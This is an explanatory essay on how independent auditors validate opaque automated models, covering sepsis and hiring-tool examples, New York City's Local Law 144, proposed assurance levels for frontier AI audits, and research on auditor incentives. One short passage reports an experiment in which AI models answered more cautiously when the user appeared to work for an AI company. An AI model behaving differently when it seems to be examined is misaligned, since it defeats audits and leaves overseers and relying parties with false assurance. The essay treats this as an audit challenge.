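# How independent auditors can credibly validate opaque automated models

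## What an independent audit of an opaque model is

In an independent audit of an automated model, someone outside the organisation that built the model checks a claim about it and reports a conclusion to people who will act on it. The model may be a credit score, a program that ranks job applicants, software that warns nurses about a failing patient, or a chatbot. The practice comes from finance, where a company's accounts are too long and too private for every shareholder to check, so an accountant examines them and signs an opinion. Audits of models are much newer and far less settled. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard yet existed for a rigorous one.

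An independent audit involves three parties. The auditor comes from outside the developer and examines the model or the developer's claims about it. The auditee is the organisation being audited, usually the developer but sometimes the deployer (whoever uses the model). The relying party is anyone who acts on the auditor's conclusion without checking it, such as a customer, regulator, insurer, court or patient. The audit is for the relying party, who would not need an auditor if they could check the model themselves.

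### Complexity and secrecy

A model is opaque when outsiders cannot predict its behaviour by inspecting it. That can happen because the model is too complex to read, because its owner keeps it secret, or both.

Complexity alone can make a model opaque. Some developers release all of a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. Anyone can download them, but there are billions, and nobody can tell by reading them which medical questions the model will answer wrongly.

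COMPAS, a score some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is opaque because its maker treats the weighting of the inputs as a trade secret. A Wisconsin judge considered a COMPAS score when sentencing Eric Loomis, who argued that he could not challenge the score because nobody would show him how it was calculated. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016. Loomis would have had the same problem with a simple formula, because even a sum of ten numbers is opaque if its owner keeps it secret.

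A contract or a court order can quickly end a model's secrecy, but it does not reduce the model's complexity. To understand a complex model, the auditor has to experiment, either by feeding it inputs and recording the outputs or by probing its internals with specialised tools. Most commercial models require both legal access and experiments, which is one reason why publishing more documents does not make auditors unnecessary. Another reason, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), is that many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential, and the public could not interpret them without expert help anyway. Financial auditors and product-testing laboratories already work around this by studying private material and publishing a conclusion.

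### One hospital, several kinds of check

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a model that reads each patient's record every hour and estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer claims that, of every 100 patients who develop sepsis, the model flags at least 80 before a doctor starts treating them for it. A threshold like that, stated in advance, is the criterion against which an auditor judges the claim.

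In a first-party check, the developer's own staff test the model. In a second-party check, a customer tests it, as when a hospital's statisticians test a model before the hospital signs the contract. The hospital is outside the developer but has a stake in the deal. A customer usually wants the truth, but may want it less if its director has already announced the purchase. In a third-party check, the tester is a university team or laboratory with no stake in the sale, and this is what "independent" ordinarily means. Third-party status is little evidence that the tester is free from the developer's influence, because a laboratory that the developer picks, pays and can drop next year still formally qualifies.

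Vendors also use four words almost interchangeably for what are different jobs:

- An **evaluation** is a measurement. The laboratory runs the model over 10,000 past admissions and reports that it flagged 74 of every 100 sepsis cases in time. That is a number without a verdict.
- **Validation** establishes whether the model suits a particular use. A model that did well in a large teaching hospital may do badly in a small one that orders fewer blood tests, because it has less to work with.
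- An **audit** starts from a claim and a criterion, gathers evidence and ends in a conclusion for which the auditor answers. Here the conclusion would be that the claim of 80 in 100 does not hold. The evidence often includes evaluations, but also records and interviews with staff.
- **Certification** is a formal statement by some body that a product meets a published standard, commonly on the strength of an audit and for a fixed period. The next hospital to consider the model may see the certificate and never the report behind it.

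In practice, people use these terms less consistently. New York City's hiring law requires a "bias audit", but the auditor calculates how often a tool favours people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group, and the law sets no pass mark, so this is an evaluation by the definitions above. In banking, "validation" covers much of what other fields would call an audit.

Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" in a wider sense than any of these. They count general-purpose systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the best. Their auditor has deep access to non-public information, and both verifies the developer's safety and security claims and judges the whole company's practices against relevant standards. They define auditing this broadly to avoid what they call an abstraction error, in which someone examines one component in isolation and treats the result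 as a verdict on the whole. The hospital could easily make that mistake, because its sepsis model might be as accurate as the developer claims while the alerts go to a screen that nobody watches at night.

### Three conditions of a credible audit

A relying party has good reason to believe an audit only if the auditor can find the fault, is free to report it, and writes for readers who understand what the report means. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, lists almost the same conditions: an evaluator needs enough evidence and the freedom to report unfavourable findings, and readers need to understand both the conclusions and their limits. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may offer it. But the list does not depend on anyone's word, because the hospital's audit fails if any one condition is removed.

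An auditor who is honest, secure in the job and a clear writer can still give a false pass, which is the approval of a model that does not meet the criterion. Suppose a model must give early warning in 80 of every 100 sepsis cases, and the developer gives the auditor only the model's alerts and each patient's final diagnosis. The auditor counts 84 alerts per 100 cases and approves the model. But 30 of those alerts came after a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, because the model uses antibiotic orders as an input, so it gave early warning in only 54 cases. The auditor's integrity could not have prevented this mistake, because the data contained no times of day to show which alerts came late.

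More data might not be enough either if the model behaves differently when it is being examined. Krywko describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave leading models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company.

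Suppose the auditor now gets the missing times, finds the 30 late alerts and writes them up. The contract lets the developer remove proprietary information before the report is released, and the developer cuts the paragraph about antibiotic orders because it says the list of inputs is a trade secret. Everything left in the report is true, but the hospital buys the model without ever seeing the finding. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects similar disputes over AI companies' reports, and told Krywko that redaction would be more a political and commercial question than a technical one.

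The last failure, which Desai warns about, is that a customer takes a limited finding as a general endorsement. This can happen even when no data is missing and nobody applies pressure. Suppose the developer fixes the model, and the auditor tests it properly and states in the full report that it meets the criterion for adults on general wards. The auditor also discloses, on page nine, that they did not test it on children. The hospital's purchasing committee reads "meets the criterion" and switches the model on in every ward, including the children's ward, where a heart rate that would alarm a doctor in an adult can be healthy.

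In each case two of the conditions held completely and the hospital was still misled, so strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. The conditions can also conflict, because an arrangement that helps an auditor find a fault can make the same auditor less willing to report it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is as stuck as an auditor with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. But he objects to giving them a badge and a desk inside the company, because they will go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise their friends.

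### Who does the work

Non-profit evaluators such as METR and Transluce do some of the most closely watched testing of the largest models. Anthropic and OpenAI are both using outside evaluators more, and some of these evaluators now work inside the companies. However, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) notes open questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

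Governments have their own testing bodies, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. The US government signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The US centre for this work is part of the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. With public funding, an auditor doesn't depend on the company it audits, but it can still depend on others. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

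Accounting and testing firms, by contrast, have long experience with controls and paperwork but less with neural networks. Desai points to a joint offering from the American accountants' institute (AICPA) and a company called AIUC. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a service company's controls, with technical tests of AI agents that the assessors repeat every quarter. The other auditors are academics. Some test products from outside without asking permission, and some work by invitation; Chiodo says he has audited around 30 AI companies.

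Few of these groups have everything a full audit needs. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it lacks. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that most outside assessments still relied on public information and products. When developers gave more access, they typically did so under one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and they kept substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results.

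### Where a law or a public pledge calls for it

No general duty to audit opaque models exists. What exists is a patchwork, and some of it asks for less than an independent audit.

| Rule or pledge | Who must act | What it calls for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City hiring law (Local Law 144) | Employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen candidates | An independent bias audit no more than a year old, with a public summary | In force; the city has enforced it since July 2023 |
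| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | A yearly independent audit of compliance, at the company's expense | In force |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems and of general-purpose models | High-risk systems: a check before sale, by an outside body only in some cases. Most capable general-purpose models: evaluations, which the developer may run | General-purpose duties in force since August 2025, with Commission enforcement since August 2026; duties for AI in medical devices do not apply yet |
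| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories with the most capable models | Independent outside evaluators, with exceptions | Voluntary; one way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| US bank model-risk guidance | Banks | Validation by people independent of the model's development, who may be the bank's own staff | Supervisory guidance, first issued in 2011; not a statute |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Large developers of frontier models | A yearly audit by an independent third party | Signed July 2026; audits begin in 2028 |
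| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | An outside auditor to assess internal controls | Voluntary; companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |

The White House Accord is the newest and loosest of these. President Trump and leaders of the six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. It commits each company to an "independent external auditor" and to a board committee that will evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the commitments "morally binding", and the administration announced no means of enforcing them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Desai objects that the text leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest.

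No dates were given until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against.

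Illinois has gone further by passing a statute that covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 1 January 2028, each developer must retain an auditor with demonstrated technical expertise in the safety of such models, and must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. However, the auditor assesses compliance with the Act, a large part of which is following a safety framework that the developer writes for itself, so a company could pass by following an undemanding framework.

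It is also unclear who will do these audits. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, presents the objection that the statute describes a profession that does not exist. Other states have started by trying to establish the profession. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, lists among the 2026 measures a Virginia study of how to license auditors and two California bills, one to develop standards and the other to create a state register and bar anyone not on it from offering an AI audit.

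## Deciding what to test and how much certainty to seek

An auditor cannot test whether a model is fair, accurate or safe until somebody turns those words into claims that evidence could contradict. Such a claim specifies the system and its version, the population, the use, the measure, the threshold and the period. The developer's sepsis claim in the hospital example had a measure and a threshold but no population, so the purchasing committee could assume it covered children.

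### From a vague claim to a testable one

Suppose an employer uses software that scores job applications and advertises that it "screens fairly". Nobody could disprove this, because the employer can always retreat to another meaning of "fairly". An auditor might rebuild the claim like this:

| Part | A testable version | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Version 4.2 of the software, with the employer's cut-off of 70 points | The vendor changes the software in March and keeps quoting January's result |
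| Population and use | Applicants for customer-service jobs in the New York office, where the score decides who gets an interview | A result for engineers in Texas stands in for one about New York |
| Measure | Each group's interview rate, divided by the rate of the group with the highest | The employer switches to average scores when the interview rates look bad |
| Threshold | At least 0.8 for each sex and each racial or ethnic group | Any result counts as fair |
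| Period | Applications received from January to June 2026 | The employer picks its best month |

If women got interviews at 71% of the men's rate in those six months, the claim is false, whatever the employer meant by fairness.

The testable claim also covers much less than the advertisement. It leaves out age, disability, and whether the tool finds good workers, so software that picked applicants at random would satisfy it. Whoever words the claim therefore decides which faults the audit cannot find.

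Claims about safety are harder to define precisely. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for a short audit, in which three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could "reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Before testing starts, someone has to decide what counts as novel and how many successes in how many attempts count as reliable. Otherwise an auditor could sign that conclusion even if the model broke into a computer in two out of ten attempts.

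### Model, product or organisation

The employer sets the 70-point cut-off in the table, and the vendor's model would work with any other. A claim that includes the cut-off is therefore about a product in use. The auditor has to choose deliberately what to audit, because each choice leaves something out.

An audit of the model alone is the easiest to repeat and compare, but it leaves out the cut-offs, filters, instructions and people around the model. A system can also fail a test that each of its parts passes. If an employer uses three screening tools in a row, and women pass each one at 90% of the men's rate, each tool meets a threshold of 80%. The three together do not, because women get through all of them at only 73% of the men's rate (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Conversely, a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

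Even an audit of the whole product does not cover the rest of the company. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer runs many systems, including internal research models and versions built for particular customers, and the public one may behave best. They also describe a company that defends its public service well but leaves the storage for its model's weights exposed. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditor had approved.

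For these reasons they want audits of the most capable developers to cover the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. That is a good argument for a regulator worried about a company's total risk, but a weaker one for the hospital, which is buying one product. An auditor covering a whole company can test only some of its systems in depth, and will probably never visit the ward where nobody watches the alert screen at night. The right unit to audit depends on the decision the relying party has to make.

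### Local Law 144 and the impact ratio

In New York City's hiring law the legislature and a city department, rather than the auditor, made most of these choices. The rules that accompany the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) define the measure exactly. It is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the impact ratio with an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. If the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two.

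US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and does not settle whether an employer has broken discrimination law. Local Law 144 sets no threshold.

The city's rules include a worked example with about 2,570 applicants. Women's ratio is 0.979, and the lowest for any racial or ethnic group is 0.84. When sex and race are combined, Native American women have a ratio of 0.789, because the tool selected 7 of the 17 who applied, compared with 215 of 412 white men. One more selection would have raised their ratio to 0.90, so chance alone can move a group this small across the 0.8 threshold. The rules let the auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which in this example would remove the only ratio below 0.8. The exclusion makes statistical sense, but it can leave the smallest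 groups with no finding.

For tools that give scores, the rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and exactly half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates parity. If the employer interviews only the top 20 and 18 of them are men, the women's interview rate is a ninth of the men's, and the audit would not reveal it. Filippi and colleagues (2023), in a paper also called *Local Law 144*, warned while the rules were still in draft that the proposed measures for scores understated bias in a range of theoretical cases.

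### An employer's discretion over coverage

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weighs the software's score equally with a recruiter's rating can therefore treat the tool as outside the law, while one that gives the same score slightly more weight needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision.

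In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied how employers used this freedom. In the autumn of 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 employers' audit reports and 13 employers' notices telling applicants about the tool.

Wright and colleagues don't conclude that the roughly 95% of employers with no posted audit broke the law, because such an employer may not use a covered tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may have hidden its report well. They call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of 26 firms that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer that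 its tool wasn't covered. The sample came from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may differ for warehouses or restaurants.

The reports that employers posted looked very favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues doubt that these results reflect the market, because auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, fall below that line. Some of those auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. Employers have an incentive to do this, because the penalty for not posting an audit is at most $1,500 per violation per day, whereas posting a bad one gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers withheld bad results, but their data fit that explanation.

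In a larger collection of 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues had found by November 2024, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This less favorable result is compatible with the earlier one because an audit that follows the city's template has 23 ratios and counts toward the 53% if even one is low. It still undermines any claim that published audits are uniformly clean.

Even these ratios may be far from the truth, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could affect the ratios by assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to a single group. If *s* of a group's *n* recorded applicants were selected, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

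In the city's worked example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, and another 250 applicants were of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the group's selection rate would drop from 44% to 27%, and its impact ratio from 0.84 to 0.51. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. Across the published audits, 70% of ratios could be below 0.8 under the worst-case assumption. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they distributed the applicants with missing data in the same proportions as the known ones, the share of ratios below 0.8 fell to 28%.

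### Enforcement since 2023

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law but has mostly waited for complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The department had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools, according to Hoodline (2026). The low number is weak evidence that employers were complying, because many complaints may not have reached the department. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never did. In one of those calls, the city told the caller to complain to the employer.

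The department had also checked 32 companies that had posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The comparison gives no information about the much larger number of companies that had posted nothing.

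The city accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations beyond those in complaints or to find out why it received so few, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI Consulting Group, still expect firmer enforcement, which would benefit DCI because it sells these audits.

Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission, a larger budget and staff, and a new research division. The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. A city council bill from May 2026 would create an office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of hiring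 algorithms and other tools, but only of their effects on the city's own employees. Stricter enforcement could catch employers who post a defective audit or none, but the audit would still have no threshold, and a median score would still not describe how an employer picks its top 20.

### How much certainty to seek

Even when a claim is fully specified, the auditor still has to decide how hard to look for evidence against it. The level of assurance is how much confidence the audit is designed to give in its conclusion. Accountants work at two main levels, and readers of their reports can tell which one applies.

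A company's annual audit provides reasonable assurance. The accountant tests the records against outside evidence, for example by asking the bank to confirm a balance or by counting stock in the warehouse, and then states an opinion that the accounts are fair. This gives high but not absolute confidence, because the accountant works from samples and may miss a carefully hidden fraud. A review, which is common for quarterly figures, provides only limited assurance because the accountant checks less. The accountant mainly questions managers and looks for inconsistent numbers, and then reports that nothing came up to suggest the accounts are wrong.

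Local Law 144 makes no such distinction. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules leave the auditor to decide what evidence to collect and how to get access to the algorithm. In the city's worked example, the vendor gives the auditor the applicant data. An auditor could calculate the ratios correctly from that data without checking that it is accurate.

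Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for developers of the most capable models. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and relies less on trust. They roughly estimated the costs themselves.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor still takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, mostly through black-box access (sending inputs and seeing outputs), plus a few internal documents | Most of what the company states, including that staff follow the written policies | $300,000–$600,000 |
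| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Key systems, with some access to their internals; records, logs and staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system or decision, with white-box access (to the internals) for all models | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
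| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and tests of the chips | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat or a way to break well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most in practice. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on the company's statements, and Brundage and colleagues admit that such work would not count as an audit in some other fields. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself, for instance by rerunning some of the company's tests. Both levels are better at catching mistakes than fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

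According to a January 2026 paper, AAL-3 is very difficult at best and AAL-4 is infeasible. At AAL-3, the auditor must be able to rule out a large undisclosed training run, which requires accounting for how the company uses its computing power. Nobody yet does this accounting well. AAL-3 also requires several accredited auditors, funding from a source other than the auditee, and an oversight body that reads the unredacted reports. The paper still calls for an accreditation scheme to be set up.

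AAL-4's standard comes from the verification of arms control treaties, and an audit at this level has to hold up against a well-funded company determined to cheat. It would require checks on the hardware, several audit teams that share no dependencies, and probably government involvement. The authors thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if heavy investment began soon.

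One weakness of this scale is that a higher AAL means both stronger evidence and a wider subject, from one system up to the whole company. Accountants keep these apart, and an auditor can be very sure about a narrow subject. For example, the hospital might want strong evidence that one sepsis model works on its adult wards and have no interest in the developer's other products. The hospital would do better to state the unit of audit and the level of assurance separately.

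The evaluators now embedded in Anthropic and OpenAI have some of what AAL-2 calls for, mainly time and conversations with staff. The level of assurance depends on how many of the company's statements they have checked, so working inside the company does not raise it by itself. Even with staff access, an evaluator has to trust that there is no undisclosed training run unless someone has accounted for the computing power. AAL-3 would also require independent funding and the authority to examine any system.

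### Signs of a badly chosen claim

A relying party can often recognise a weak claim before reading any results. One warning sign is that the auditee wrote the criterion, as developers largely will under the Illinois law. A developer can keep a promise to "review dangerous test results before release" by reviewing them and releasing the model anyway. Checking such promises is still useful because customers may have relied on them, but the auditor should also judge whether they are adequate. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own measures and criteria. Some auditors have already gone beyond a minimum set by others. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) treats a company's governance and risk assessment as prerequisites for a rigorous bias audit under Local Law 144.

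Another sign is that no result would have counted as a failure. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that marked hiring tools as having "passed" its standards, even where most applicants' race or sex was missing. They found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Its clients may all have had good tools, or those whose tools failed may not have published their audits. An auditor can avoid this problem by writing down, before testing, which result would lead them to reject the claim, and by holding off on the audit if they can't think of one.

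The most serious sign is that the auditor tested a use other than the real one. Local Law 144 allows "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and in one audit the scores came from a random-number function, so the resulting ratios didn't measure the tool. Real data can have a similar problem, because the law lets employers that use the same tool share an audit built on their pooled records. As Gerchick and colleagues point out, an employer could post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

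## Choosing and paying an auditor who is free to report bad news

In most audits of automated models, the organization being audited chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to rehire the auditor the next year. Under this arrangement, auditors tend to pass models that should fail, even when nobody offers a bribe, because they fear losing the client and come to see the evidence as the client does.

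### What an honest report can cost

Suppose a laboratory tests the claim that the sepsis model gives early warning in 80 of every 100 cases, and finds that it does so in 74. The developer pays the laboratory $100,000 a year and would probably stay for another four years after a pass, so reporting the result puts $400,000 in future fees at risk. A false pass costs the laboratory nothing unless someone discovers it. If the chance of discovery is 5% and the scandal would cost $2 million in lost business, the expected cost of a false pass is $100,000, a quarter of the fees put at risk by an honest report.

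Few auditors would reason this coldly, but the market can produce the same result even if none do. Developers drop strict auditors and keep lenient ones, so after some years the lenient ones have most of the work. Credit-rating agencies face the same pressure because bond issuers pay for the ratings.

The example also suggests two remedies. If someone other than the developer picks next year's auditor, the $400,000 no longer depends on the result. If a second laboratory repeats enough of the tests to raise the chance of discovery to 25%, a false pass has an expected cost of $500,000 and is no longer worthwhile.

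The threat of discovery does little to deter an auditor who sincerely believes that a faulty model deserves to pass. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, gave participants the same information about a fictional company and asked them to value it, some as the seller's auditor and others as the buyer's. The seller's auditors gave higher values. The experimenters then asked for private estimates and paid for accuracy, so favouring the client could only cost participants money. The gap remained, which suggests that people believed their own biased figures.

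Professional accountants can also be swayed by who hires them. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, describes a study in which working accountants judged ambiguous bookkeeping decisions. They were about 30% more likely to accept a company's accounting when they imagined that the company had hired them than when they imagined working for an outside investor.

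The experiments were short exercises with little at stake. In a real audit, a second reviewer might catch the bias, but much larger fees and years of acquaintance with the client might increase it. The experiments are good evidence that bias can arise without intent, but not a reliable measure of its size in practice.

Auditing a model requires many judgment calls that can favour the developer. The laboratory has to decide whether an alert counts as early if it arrives in the same minute as the antibiotic order, and whether to exclude patients who were already very ill on arrival. If six such decisions each add one case in the developer's favour, the count rises from 74 to 80, and the laboratory could defend every decision.

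### Inspectors with competitors

New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars, which private garages chosen by the drivers carry out. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. The rules restricted what garages could charge, so leniency was one of the few ways left to attract drivers.

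The evidence is observational, and areas with many garages may differ from areas with few in ways the researchers could not measure. But garages lost customers after failing their cars, as one would expect if drivers were looking for garages that would pass them. This also matters for AI policy, because Brundage and colleagues want the supply of auditors to grow quickly. If developers still choose their own auditors, each new auditor gives them another chance to find one who will pass a model that others would fail.

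*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines what makes inspectors stricter, using nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit and when the same individual had audited the factory before. Less experienced or less trained teams also reported fewer, as did all-male teams. Nobody knew how many violations each factory had, so a short list could mean a lenient auditor or a clean factory. Still, the findings on payment and repeat visits fit what Moore and colleagues saw in the laboratory. The finding on training suggests that independence isn't enough, since a poorly trained auditor with no ties to the factory can still miss violations.

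### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing these incentives works comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution control board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to change this for about half of 473 plants, picked at random, over two years. The other plants carried on as before. The reform had four parts:

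- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Engineers from independent technical colleges made backchecks: they returned to a random sample of the sites and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the backchecks.

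The engineers also took measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, as one would expect if some auditors had chosen numbers that would comply.

Auditors under the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report that a plant met a limit when it did not. The improvement did not come from hiring better people, because some auditors worked in both groups during the same period and reported more truthfully at the reformed plants, which were no longer their customers.

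When the researchers measured emissions at the end of the experiment, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely plants differ). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme cases, so those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. In 2015 the board adopted random assignment of auditors across the state.

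Nobody knows how much each part of the reform contributed, because the plants in it got random assignment, the pooled fee and backchecks together. Accuracy pay was added a year later, which gives a hint of its effect, but by then the auditors had also had a year to learn that their work was being checked. Accuracy pay requires backchecks, so testing every possible combination would have taken 12 groups of about 39 plants each, too few to detect any but the largest differences. A government that copies only the pooled fee therefore can't count on an 80% drop in false passes.

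The method carries over fairly well to models. A second laboratory could backcheck the sepsis audit by drawing 500 of the 10,000 admissions at random, running them through the same version of the model and comparing the alerts. For a hiring tool, it could recalculate the impact ratios from the raw applications. The State Comptroller did something similar in New York City by rechecking the companies that the city department had already reviewed.

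Backchecks are harder when the auditor's finding is a judgment, such as whether a company's safety culture is adequate. Two honest experts may disagree, and auditors paid for agreement would learn to guess what the other expert will say. Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant and a law that required plants to take part, whereas an AI company that invites an auditor in can withdraw the invitation.

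### What each safeguard buys

**Bans on equity and consulting** remove the most obvious conflicts of interest. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred American accountants from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. Studies from the same year disagreed about whether fees for such services had done harm. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that paid their auditor heavily for other work, while DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no link between these fees and the auditor's willingness to warn that a company might fail. A ban on equity has few drawbacks, but a ban on consulting has more in a young field, because the few people who know how to test a large model are also the ones developers want to hire for advice.

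**Disclosure** is the cheapest safeguard and the weakest when used alone. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people guess the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Disclosure is still worth requiring, because nobody can enforce a ban on conflicts that stay hidden.

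**Cooling-off periods** stop auditors from going straight to work for a client, and a client's staff from going straight to work for its auditor. Sarbanes-Oxley sets a one-year period for auditors who take a senior financial post at a company they have audited. Brundage and colleagues want such periods in both directions for AI. The case for them rests more on common sense than on measurement, since an auditor who hopes for a job with a client has a reason to be agreeable. They would also shrink the pool of qualified AI auditors, because many of the people best able to examine a frontier developer have recently worked for one.

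**Rotating auditors** has some support from the supply-chain audits, where individual auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had already visited. But a new auditor has to learn the system, and a model developer's records can take weeks to understand. Replacing the individual auditors while keeping the same firm preserves some of that knowledge, but the firm still fears losing the client.

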